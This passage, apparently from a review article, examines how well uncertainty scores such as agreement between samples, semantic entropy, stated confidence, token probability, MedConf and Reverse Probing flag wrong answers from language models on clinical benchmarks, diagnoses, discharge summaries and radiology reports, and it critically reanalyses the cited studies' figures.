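For GPT-4o, the filter removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones. It missed about 79 wrong answers, which made up nearly a quarter of the answers it kept. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate, but its answers varied less, so at the same threshold the filter kept more of them, including about 181 wrong ones. A radiologist would have been left with more undetected errors from the more accurate model. Even a lower threshold would miss errors that a model makes consistently.

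*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to cause errors. They resemble familiar clinical cases, but the familiar answer is wrong. The models tested, including OpenAI's o1 (a reasoning model from 2024), did worse than physicians and were overconfident in their answers.

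If a familiar pattern is strong enough to mislead the model once, it will probably mislead it in most samples, so that they agree on a wrong answer. In a clinic, a warning matters most for a patient like the one whose chest pain resembles an embolism but comes from a torn aorta. The familiar answer is usually correct on ordinary exam questions, so a benchmark built from them will contain few of these errors and will overstate how reliable agreement between samples is.

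### What an answer key cannot show

A list of options also gives the model part of the answer. Choosing pulmonary embolism from four diagnoses is easier than naming it without options, and a model that would never have mentioned a torn aorta may select it from a list. Removing the list can therefore change both accuracy and uncertainty. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that fully open questions would be closer to clinical practice, but point out that correct answers to them are hard to define.

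Scoring only the chosen letter also misses errors in the reasoning, such as the false claim in the murmur example that no option was diastolic. A clinician reading a longer answer relies on its reasons, dose and warnings, any of which can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part to check.

These benchmarks also count every wrong option the same. Mistaking one harmless rash for another lowers the AUROC as much as missing meningitis, so a method could raise its score by catching mainly the errors that don't matter. To weight errors by their potential harm, a clinician would have to judge each answer, which automatic scoring was meant to avoid.

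## Diagnosis and treatment cases: expert-graded answers, patient records and consultations

Physician graders can accept a correct diagnosis in unfamiliar wording and reject a tenfold overdose that would score well on word overlap. Savage and colleagues had physicians grade open-ended answers to 723 questions. Of these, 418 were MedQA exam questions without the answer options, and 200 were case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut off before the expert's interpretation. The other 105 were patient scenarios that two of the researchers wrote, drawing on difficult cases from general medical wards.

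The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was the most accurate. It correctly answered 69% of the exam questions, 62% of the scenarios and 32% of the case reports. Llama 2 got 22%, 21% and 14%.

### Two ways to measure agreement

The researchers measured agreement among the 15 answers to each question in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many agreed with it. In the second, the researchers combined the similarities between the answers' embedding vectors and took the answer closest to the average vector as the final one.

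Embedding agreement was best at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 depending on the model. Agreement judged by GPT-4 came second, at 0.66 to 0.74. Token probability and stated confidence often scored below 0.7, the level the researchers considered acceptable.

The embedding scores were badly calibrated because nearly all lay between 0.8 and 1.0. They were probably this high because even different diagnoses are similar pieces of text, so their vectors point in similar directions. If half of a model's answers are right and the scores average 0.9, the ECE is at least 0.4, however well the scores rank the answers. A hospital with enough graded cases could correct the scores by checking how often answers with a given score, such as 0.85, are right. Without such cases, GPT-4's count is more useful, since it can range from 1/15 to 1 and tracked the observed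 accuracy much better.

Stated confidence was too high in nearly every model and setting, even with the two-step prompt. But it separated correct from incorrect answers better in the newer models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, than in the older ones. For Llama 3 on diagnosis, it did so better than both forms of agreement. Token probability did this worse in the newer models than in the older ones, so a ranking of these two methods from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

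### The gap between diagnosis and treatment

Nearly every score worked better on diagnosis questions than on treatment questions. The table gives the AUROC of the best agreement score for each model.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The reversal for Llama 3 comes from a single embedding score. For GPT-4, the measured gap of 0.08 is about twice its standard error, so there is probably a real gap, but it could be much smaller than 0.08.

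Savage and colleagues suggest two explanations. Medical text may discuss diagnosis more than treatment choice, so models would learn less about treatment. Treatment questions also often have several acceptable answers, which lowers agreement. In an example from their treatment prompt, a woman probably has gallstone pancreatitis. The expected next step is an ultrasound, but she would also need fluids and pain relief.

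The choice of cases may also explain part of the gap. The diagnosis questions include all 200 case reports, on which GPT-4 was right about half as often as on the other questions. If GPT-4's accuracy within each source was the same for diagnosis and treatment, a score that only distinguished case reports from other questions would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on diagnosis, because most of the errors are in the case reports. On treatment, where the two sources were similar in difficulty, it would be barely better than chance. Answers about rare, complicated cases probably vary more, so agreement could get some of its advantage from separating the two sources. The results for each dataset, in the supplement, are a better basis for comparing the two tasks.

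A hospital can't assume that an uncertainty threshold chosen on diagnostic questions will catch the same share of errors in treatment advice, so it would have to grade answers of both kinds.

### Specialist exam questions in women's health

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which Savage and colleagues did not. They compared it with perplexity on questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They excluded questions that needed an image or didn't suit a short answer, which left 1,670 of 1,824. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o, the model they tested, is unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and a language model grouped the answers by meaning and compared them with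 the reference answer.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025) breaks the results down further for 1,644 of the items. Accuracy in the table is for the answers selected with semantic entropy.

| Questions | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
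| Part One (mostly knowledge) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two (mostly clinical reasoning) | 43% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, sampled at a temperature of 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy had the smallest advantage on the shortest answers, where wording varies least, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison. At a temperature of 1, the count-based form scored 0.75, almost as high as the full form. At a temperature of 0.2 it dropped to 0.67, presumably because more questions had all ten answers in one group and so tied at zero. A hospital that rents a model and uses the count-based form should therefore sample at the higher temperature.

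The researchers counted a question as wrong if its two largest groups of answers were the same size, which favours semantic entropy. A tie for the largest group always means an entropy of at least 0.69, so every tie became an error that semantic entropy had flagged. The researchers also tried stricter and looser definitions of a correct answer, which didn't significantly change the AUROC. But these definitions concern how many answers in the largest group must match the reference, so they don't test the effect of ties.

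### How far expert grading changed the result

Three specialists then reviewed a random sample of 105 questions. Measured against their marks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.57. The specialists also found that the software had grouped the answers correctly (one meaning per group, with no two groups sharing a meaning) on only 30% of the questions.

A nearly perfect result for semantic entropy is surprising, given that most of the groupings behind it were faulty. The preprint reports the marks by number of groups, and the percentages imply the number of questions in each row.

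| Groups among ten answers | Questions | Largest group right: specialists | Largest group right: automatic | Lowest-perplexity answer right: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 90% | 86% | 57% |
| 2 | 19 | 11% | 32% | 37% |
| 4 | 15 | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 5 | 19 | 5% | 11% | 11% |

The specialists' marks in the first row are inconsistent. The automatic rule marks the largest group by its lowest-perplexity answer. When all ten answers are in one group, this is also the lowest-perplexity answer overall, so both selections give the same text and the same automatic mark. But the specialists marked 90% right for one selection and 57% for the other, so they must have used different criteria for each.

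The specialists may have judged each group as a whole and marked it wrong if the software had grouped the answers badly. Most questions with several groups would then be marked wrong almost automatically, and semantic entropy would partly be predicting its own grouping errors. The specialists marked the largest group right on only 22 of the 105 questions, but they marked the lowest-perplexity answer right on more than a third.

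Ranking these questions by their number of groups gives an AUROC of about 0.95 with the specialists' marks and a little over 0.8 with the automatic ones, so the higher AUROC doesn't come from an easier sample either. The 0.76 from the full set is therefore a safer estimate of how well semantic entropy works here. Expert review does support the main finding that answers are usually right when they all agree and that perplexity is a weak guide. The specialists still marked the answers to two of the 21 single-group questions wrong, and no entropy threshold could have caught these errors.

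In these two expert-graded studies, agreement and semantic entropy outperformed token probability. Apart from the doubtful 0.97, the scores were lower than on Testoni and Calixto's multiple-choice benchmark, where semantic entropy mostly scored above 0.8. The models and questions differ, but the lack of answer options probably explains part of the difference.

### Next-word probability is not pre-test probability

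Exam writers choose details that lead to an answer. A patient record contains whatever the staff measured, and the question is often how likely a disease is before a further test. Clinicians call this estimate the pre-test probability, and they need it to interpret the test:

$$\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{no disease}\mid\text{positive})}=\frac{P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{no disease})}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

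Suppose a test detects 90% of pneumonias and is negative in 80% of patients without pneumonia. A positive result raises a pre-test probability of 20% to 53%, and one of 90% to 98%. The patient at 53% may need another test, and the patient at 98% probably needs treatment.

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's probabilities can be used to estimate uncertainty in diagnoses, using the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

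They obtained probabilities in three ways. First, they asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as options, and took the relative probability of the two letters. Second, they asked the model to state a percentage. Third, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the model's hidden states. This classifier is a trained probe, but its labels were the patients' diagnoses, not whether the model's answers were right. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the original measurements.

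The letter probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.50 and the stated percentages 0.51, so neither distinguished patients with a disease from those without it. The classifier that used the original measurements did better than every method that used a language model. The probe came closest and nearly matched it on sepsis. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
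|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Letter probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The letter probability, here the probability of "Yes", was always between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. The ECE of a near-constant score is roughly its distance from the share of patients with the disease, so it was low for sepsis, which 43% had, and high for heart failure, which 11% had. The letter probability therefore looks better calibrated on sepsis than the classifier trained on the measurements, but this comparison is misleading.

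The stated percentages were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Giving every patient an 11% probability would achieve a similar result, so the low ECE alone doesn't show that Llama could distinguish between patients.

A language model's probability for the next word reflects which words tend to follow similar text. Ordinary training doesn't compare the probability of "Yes" with the share of patients with a given temperature and white cell count who turn out to have sepsis. A model may have been trained on text that states how common heart failure is and still be unable to combine that figure with 30 or so measurements from one patient. The classifier learns from its labelled cases how such measurements relate to the diagnosis.

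The probe's better result doesn't show that the language models had estimated the risk internally. Their hidden states may only have contained the measurements, and the classifier could have learned from the labels how to predict risk from them. The probe was also sensitive to irrelevant changes in the text. Adding ethnicity lowered the Mistral probe's AUROC for sepsis from 0.71 to 0.64.

The test put the language models at some disadvantage, since they are old and were given no examples to learn from and no clinical notes. The template also described every patient as "getting worse", which may have raised the stated percentages. A newer model with full notes could well do better, but showing this would require comparing it with a simple classifier on the same patients, which most studies in this field don't do.

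Without fine-tuning, models also rarely recognised diagnostic uncertainty in MIMIC, another set of hospital records. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports an accuracy of 0.057 for the best of these models, compared with 0.594 to 0.658 for models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

### Why confidence should start low

In a consultation, the clinician also has to decide when to stop asking questions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An overconfident model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 and proposes surgery. A better model asks further questions, and diagnoses gastroenteritis after the patient reports that he has watery diarrhoea and that his wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

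Appendicitis fits everything the patient said at first, but so do other diseases. If $I$ is the history so far, a calibrated confidence in diagnosis $d$ is $P(d\mid I)$, the share of patients with this history who have $d$. It can't be high for any diagnosis while several remain plausible. If $J$ is the answer to the next question, then

$$\mathbb{E}_J\Big[\max_d P(d\mid I,J)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_d P(d\mid I)$$

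so confidence in the leading diagnosis should, on average, rise or stay the same as the history fills in. An invented example shows how much a single question can add. Assume that 80% of patients with gastroenteritis have diarrhoea, but only 10% of those with the other two conditions do.

| History | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Urinary infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, nausea, slight fever | 40% | 35% | 25% |
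| The same, with diarrhoea | 12% | 81% | 7% |
| The same, without diarrhoea | 55% | 11% | 34% |

Before asking about diarrhoea, a calibrated model would give its leading diagnosis a probability of 40%. After the answer, it would give its leading diagnosis 81% for the roughly one third of patients who have diarrhoea and 55% for the rest, an average of 64%. For a patient with diarrhoea, the leading diagnosis changes and confidence in the original one falls from 40% to 12%, so a good confidence estimate doesn't have to rise at every step.

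A model's confidence in a diagnosis should start low, but how low depends on how common the disease is. During an influenza outbreak, one sentence reporting a fever and a cough might justify 70% confidence in influenza. But a model that gives appendicitis a 98% probability after the first complaint will be wrong far more than 2% of the time.

### A benchmark in which the history arrives in stages

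Ren and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether confidence behaves this way. It has 171 cases from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, which they used GPT-4.1 to rewrite as dialogues. Another 231 cases come from MediTOD, which they describe as real doctor–patient dialogues, and 181 come from MedQA, without the answer options. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis at six stages, first from a single sentence or exchange and then from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the case.

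The researchers compared 27 methods: ten based on token probabilities, 13 based on repeated samples, and four that ask the model to assess its answer. They could test GPT-4.1 with only the 11 methods that require just the model's text output. For both models, accuracy rose almost linearly with the amount of information. The table shows how closely average confidence followed this rise across the six stages, measured by Pearson correlation.

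| Score | Model | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Llama 3.1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Agreement | GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Stated confidence followed accuracy best overall. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that it is a poor guide, because a correlation shows only whether two quantities move together. If accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 50% while stated confidence rose steadily from 90% to 95%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but confidence would exceed accuracy by an average of about 62 points. Ren and colleagues don't report calibration error, so their results show that stated confidence rose with the evidence, but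 not whether it started low enough. With only six data points, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

They show the weakness of agreement between samples using the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Influenza, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained mostly on text about influenza may name it in every sample. Agreement is then high when the least is known about the patient. If later details lead the model to split its answers between two diagnoses, agreement can even fall as accuracy rises.

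Predictable tokens again raised the average token probability of an uncertain answer. In the wrong diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity", only the first of the five tokens had a low probability, so the average was 0.75.

### Checking a diagnosis against its expected symptoms

Ren and colleagues then developed MedConf, which compares the patient's history with the usual features of the proposed diagnosis. After the model makes a diagnosis, a search program retrieves the 15 most relevant passages from PubMed, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls. The model turns these into a list of diagnostic criteria and rates each as strong, moderate or weak. It then labels each criterion as supported by the history, contradicted by it or missing from it, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

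For the patient with stomach pain, the list for appendicitis has eight criteria. The history supports two of them: nausea, which the model rated as strong, and fever, which it rated as moderate. Pain and tenderness in the lower right abdomen are also strong criteria, but the patient hasn't mentioned either. Blood tests and imaging are missing as well. The table compares the resulting score with those of three other methods for the same diagnosis.

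| Method | How the score arises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Tokens at 0.32, 0.97 and 1.00 | 76 |
| Agreement | 10 of 15 samples name appendicitis | 67 |
| Stated confidence after an explanation | The model notes that other causes are possible | 60 |
| MedConf | Two of eight criteria supported | 30 |

Clinicians can also use the list to decide what to ask or examine next, which they can't do with a bare number. MedConf prompts the model to consider how many criteria the history supports and how important they are, and the model then chooses the 30 without a formula. MedConf is therefore a form of stated confidence in which the model reviews the evidence first. Whether 30 is right depends on what proportion of patients with this history have appendicitis. That can't be judged from the missing criteria alone, because a common disease can be likely even when most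 of its textbook signs are still unknown.

MedConf had a higher AUROC than the methods the researchers compared it with in all six settings.

| Model and dataset | MedConf | Stated confidence | Repeated samples | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
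| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 | – |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 | – |

Most of the gains are modest, and the comparison may favor MedConf. Each column of the table is supposed to show the best method of its kind. But for Llama on DDXPlus, the table lists a token score of 0.59, although the paper says that a different token score, average token probability, discriminated very well there. The paper also reports two results for MedConf in this setting, 0.72 in one table and 0.77 in another.

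The test of MedConf's parts starts from the higher AUROC, 0.77. Removing the importance ratings lowered it to 0.64, and removing the retrieved passages lowered it to 0.67. If the correct starting point is 0.72, these drops are considerably smaller, though every part still helps.

MedConf's scores were also steadier when the researchers added one or two paraphrased exchanges with no new information. The variation in each case's score, as a share of its average, was 12% for MedConf, 15% for average token probability, 24% for agreement and 48% for plain stated confidence. A stated confidence that averages 60 would therefore typically move by 29 points without any new medical information, which makes it hard to use as a signal to stop asking questions.

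Finally, they let each score control a simulated consultation, in which the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

| Score | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so the model stopped asking questions too early. A higher threshold would have led to more questions, so the length of these consultations reflects the choice of threshold as well as the score. The comparison between MedConf and agreement is fairer because their consultations were about equally long, but with 100 simulated patients, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 36% is too low for any of these systems to replace a clinician's history-taking.

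### Small samples, imperfect grades and ageing models

The answers in these studies are more realistic than multiple-choice answers, but most of the samples are small. With 105 questions, a few changed grades can move an AUROC by several points. The three datasets of Ren and colleagues have about 200 cases each. Using every case at six stages gives more answers to score, but the six answers about one patient are closely related, so they add less information than answers about six different patients would.

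Random disagreement between graders seems to be a minor problem in the study by Savage and colleagues. If the graders made mistakes independently, their 93% agreement implies that each had an error rate of about 4%. After the third physician settled the disagreements, less than 1% of the final marks would be wrong, too few to explain AUROCs in the 0.70s.

Errors that the graders share are harder to rule out. An answer had to be as correct and as specific as the reference. In another worked example from the prompts, a woman becomes breathless after hip surgery and has tiny bleeds in her skin, and the correct answer is a fat embolism. If the graders all accepted "pulmonary embolism", they would agree perfectly but miss an error that could affect her treatment. Agreement would probably also be lower on longer texts, as it was for the HealthBench responses and could be for whole radiology reports.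 Ren and colleagues don't make clear who or what marked their diagnoses as correct, so their benchmark's questions are realistic, but its grades may not come from experts.

Physician grading also makes it slow to test new models. Physicians must grade each model's answers separately, so repeating the work of Savage and colleagues would take at least 1,446 judgements per model, two for each question. This is partly why the best-graded evidence comes from models that few hospitals would now choose.

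Kim, Podlasek and colleagues measured confidence by agreement and by entropy, and found that two later models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on their misleading questions. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. The researchers chose the questions to cause errors, so the size of the overconfidence doesn't carry over to ordinary patients. The results do suggest that the switch to reasoning models did not by itself make agreement a reliable measure of confidence.

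## Clinical summaries annotated for unsupported statements

One uncertainty score can be enough for a diagnosis, which is a single claim, but a discharge summary contains many claims, most of them right, and the error may be in one drug or one dose. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. Only 36% of such summaries would be free of errors. Even a summary-level score that perfectly flagged the other 64% would not show which claims were wrong, so a clinician would have to check all 20 in each flagged summary.

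Comparing whole sampled summaries doesn't help much either. Ten summaries of one record almost never make exactly the same claims, so a strict entailment rule puts each in its own group, and the semantic entropy is 2.30 nats for every patient. Embedding similarity, by contrast, barely changes when a dose is wrong.

### Semantic entropy for each claim

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with paragraphs by scoring each claim separately. They couldn't simply regenerate each sentence, because in a biography the new sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. That variation says nothing about whether the facts are right. They worked back from each claim to questions that it could answer:

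1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. For each claim, the model writes six questions, in two batches of three.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, computes the count-based entropy, and averages it over the six questions.

Suppose a discharge summary contains the claim "Take metoprolol 50 mg twice a day", and the model is unsure only of the dose.

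| Question | New answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| What dose of metoprolol should the patient take? | 50 mg, 25 mg, 100 mg | 1.04 |
| How often should the patient take it? | Twice a day (three times) | 0 |
| Four other questions | All match the claim | 0 |
| Average | | 0.17 |

The averaging hides most of the doubt about the dose. A claim would score slightly higher, at 0.19, if two of its six questions each drew one stray answer about something harmless. If none of the questions asked about the dose, the dose claim would score 0. Farquhar and colleagues found that the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim, and they name this step as the main source of errors.

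For a summary with 20 claims, the method needs one call to split the text, 40 to write the questions and 360 to answer them, or 401 in total. It also needs between 720 and 1,440 entailment checks, though a small model can do those. In a hospital, each of the 360 answering prompts would have to include the patient's record, since the model would otherwise have no information about the patient.

GPT-4 often replied that the information was unknown or not provided, and when more than half of the answers did so, the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum. This rule suits summaries well. If a summary states a dose that the record doesn't give, a careful model should reply "not provided", and the rule would then flag the claim.

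The researchers tested the method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. The method detected the false claims better than a version of P(True) and better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test on 7,407 claims, about a quarter of them false, that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash made about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages.

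| Method | AUROC over two models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated within the text | 0.52–0.58 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.64–0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.79 |
| Claim-level semantic entropy | 0.78–0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81–0.86 |

For long texts, SeSE samples ten whole responses and links each claim to the responses that entail it. Claims with few links get high uncertainty. The method doesn't require writing questions, and for 20 claims it takes ten long samples and 200 entailment checks.

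In both tests the models wrote from memory, but a discharge summary should come from the record in the prompt, so sampling may behave differently for summaries. Neither method will flag a claim if the model misreads the record the same way in every sample.

### What "unsupported" means in the annotated summaries

Testing on clinical text requires summaries with their errors marked. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) released 200 such annotated summaries in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Doctors at a Boston hospital wrote 100 of them as discharge instructions for patients. Five set-ups of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 generated the other 100 from only 20 records.

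Two sixth-year medical students who were already working in a hospital marked every unsupported word or phrase. They first worked separately, each spending 12 to 18 minutes per summary, and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 286 unsupported statements in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the generated ones, 83 of which came from Llama 2.

The annotators checked each summary against only one section of the record, the Brief Hospital Course, though they allowed general medical advice. Of the 286 statements they marked as unsupported in the doctors' summaries, only 15 contradicted that section, and the rest were absent from it. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that the absent statements usually aren't errors, since the doctor may have taken a fact from another part of the record or changed a prescription just before the patient left. The models saw only this section, so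 an unsupported statement in their summaries is more likely to be invented, though only seven of the 114 contradicted the section.

The marks are also less certain than an exam's answer key. Only 54% of the final marks in the doctors' summaries and 59% in the generated ones were found by both annotators independently. A detector that found every statement one careful reader would mark could therefore still score well below 1.

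### Reverse Probing

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used these summaries to test uncertainty scores for individual tokens. Unsupported tokens made up 7.33% of the doctors' text and 2.05% of the generated text, which are also the chance levels for AUPRC.

Their method generates no text. It runs an existing summary through an open model twice, once after the Brief Hospital Course and once without it. At each position the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the program looks up the probability of the token $t_i$ that the summary actually contains. The effect of the record on that token is

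$$\text{PMI}_i=\log P(t_i\mid \text{record},t_{<i})-\log P(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

One of the doctors' summaries is for a patient whose record describes double vision and treatment with artificial tears. The summary mentions the tears, but also includes an instruction to continue metoprolol and simvastatin, neither of which appears in the excerpt from the record. If the record raises the probability of "artificial" from 0.01 to 0.30, the word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 3.4. If "simvastatin" has a probability of 0.02 with or without the record, its PMI is 0, which suggests that the record doesn't support it.

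The program computes up to 454 such features per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for those with 70 billion. The features include differences between the two runs, the probabilities of neighbouring tokens, and measurements of hidden states and attention. A classifier learns from the annotators' marks to predict which tokens are unsupported, much as a correctness probe learns from graded answers. The researchers trained it on 80% of the summaries and tested it on the rest. They compared it with eight existing methods, which they adapted to score tokens. The table gives the AUPRC for the best of these eight methods and for Reverse Probing using all features and the better of its tree-based classifiers.

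| Model | Doctors' text: best baseline | Doctors' text: Reverse Probing | Generated text: best baseline | Generated text: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

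On the doctors' text, semantic entropy scored 0.09 with both BioMistral and the smaller OpenBioLLM, barely above chance. On the generated text, it scored 0.11 with BioMistral and 0.07 with OpenBioLLM. The semantic entropy probe was usually the strongest baseline on generated text, and it nearly matched Reverse Probing with Llama 3.1 70B.

With OpenBioLLM 8B, Reverse Probing had an AUROC of 0.94 on generated text, but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only about 0.31. A typical generated summary has 134 words, about three of them unsupported. If precision and recall were equal, the method would flag about three words per summary, and about one of those would actually be unsupported.

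### How fair the comparison is

Reverse Probing was trained on the annotators' marks, unlike any of the baselines. Most baselines needed no training, and the semantic entropy probe was trained to predict semantic entropy. Logistic regression on the same features as Reverse Probing reached 0.36 with BioMistral and 0.44 with OpenBioLLM 8B on the doctors' text, still about three times the best baseline. So the advantage doesn't depend on a complex classifier, but it could come from the labels, from comparing runs with and without the record, or from both. Testing PMI alone, without training, and an ordinary hidden-state probe trained on the same marks would help separate these explanations.

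Xiao and colleagues adapted semantic entropy in a way that put it at a further disadvantage. They asked the model to explain each sentence of the summary ten times and measured the entropy of the explanations. But a sentence can be easy to explain and still be unsupported. Ten explanations of "continue your simvastatin" will probably all mention cholesterol, whether or not the patient takes the drug. Every token in a sentence also gets the same score. If one word in a 12-word sentence is wrong, flagging the sentence gives a precision of 8%, even though a clinician would find the flag useful. The result is therefore weak evidence against using semantic entropy for summaries, and it doesn't test the claim-level version with the record in the prompt.

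The split between training and test data is another concern for the generated summaries. Each record has five summaries, and the researchers describe splitting the data by record-summary pair. If they split these pairs at random, almost every test summary would share its record with at least one training summary. Different models may add the same unsupported statement when summarising the same record, so the classifier could recognise it from training. The doctors' summaries don't have this problem, but a fifth of them contains only about 57 unsupported statements, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

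The classifier learns to predict whether the record supports a token, which may differ from the confidence of the model that wrote it. Xiao and colleagues present the score as the model's own uncertainty, as distinct from the detection of false statements, but the models were reading text written by doctors or by other models, and the annotators' marks are the same whichever model does the reading. Being able to score another model's text can be an advantage for a hospital, since a small open model could check summaries from a rented model whose probabilities are hidden.

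The most useful feature raises a further doubt. It is the change, between the two runs, in the model's energy at a position, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$:

$$E_i=-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on which token the summary contains at that position. If "500 mg" replaced "50 mg", this feature would have the same value at the dose. The second most useful feature, the average probability of the neighbouring tokens, also leaves out the token itself. Other features, including PMI, do depend on it. Still, the classifier may partly be learning where unsupported statements tend to occur, such as in lists of home medication, rather than whether a particular dose is right. A test that swapped correct doses for wrong ones would show how much this matters.

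Reverse Probing took 17 minutes to process 100 summaries on one high-end chip, including training, while the methods that needed repeated samples took seven to eight hours. In daily use, semantic entropy would still be much slower than Reverse Probing, but the semantic entropy probe would also be fast.

Hegselmann and colleagues had tried the more direct approach of asking GPT-4 to mark unsupported statements in the summary, given the record. It found about 21% of them in both the doctors' text and the generated text. Of the statements it marked, 20% were actually unsupported in the doctors' text and 13% in the generated text. Hegselmann and colleagues counted phrases rather than tokens, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Reverse Probing. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might do much better.

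### Agreement between sampled radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports suit sampling better because the model being tested writes the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, had two specialised image models write a report for each X-ray, then sampled ten more reports at a temperature of 1. The researchers couldn't use stated confidence because these models failed to assess their own reports when prompted. ConRad, a training experiment, also compares confidence methods on radiology reports.

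For a whole report $\hat r$, the uncertainty is its average disagreement with the $T$ sampled reports $\tilde r^t$:

$$U(\hat r)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-F(\hat r,\tilde r^t)\big)$$

Here $F$ is GREEN, an automatic metric that uses a language model to match findings and count errors between two reports. The researchers judged quality by comparing the original report with the radiologist's report.

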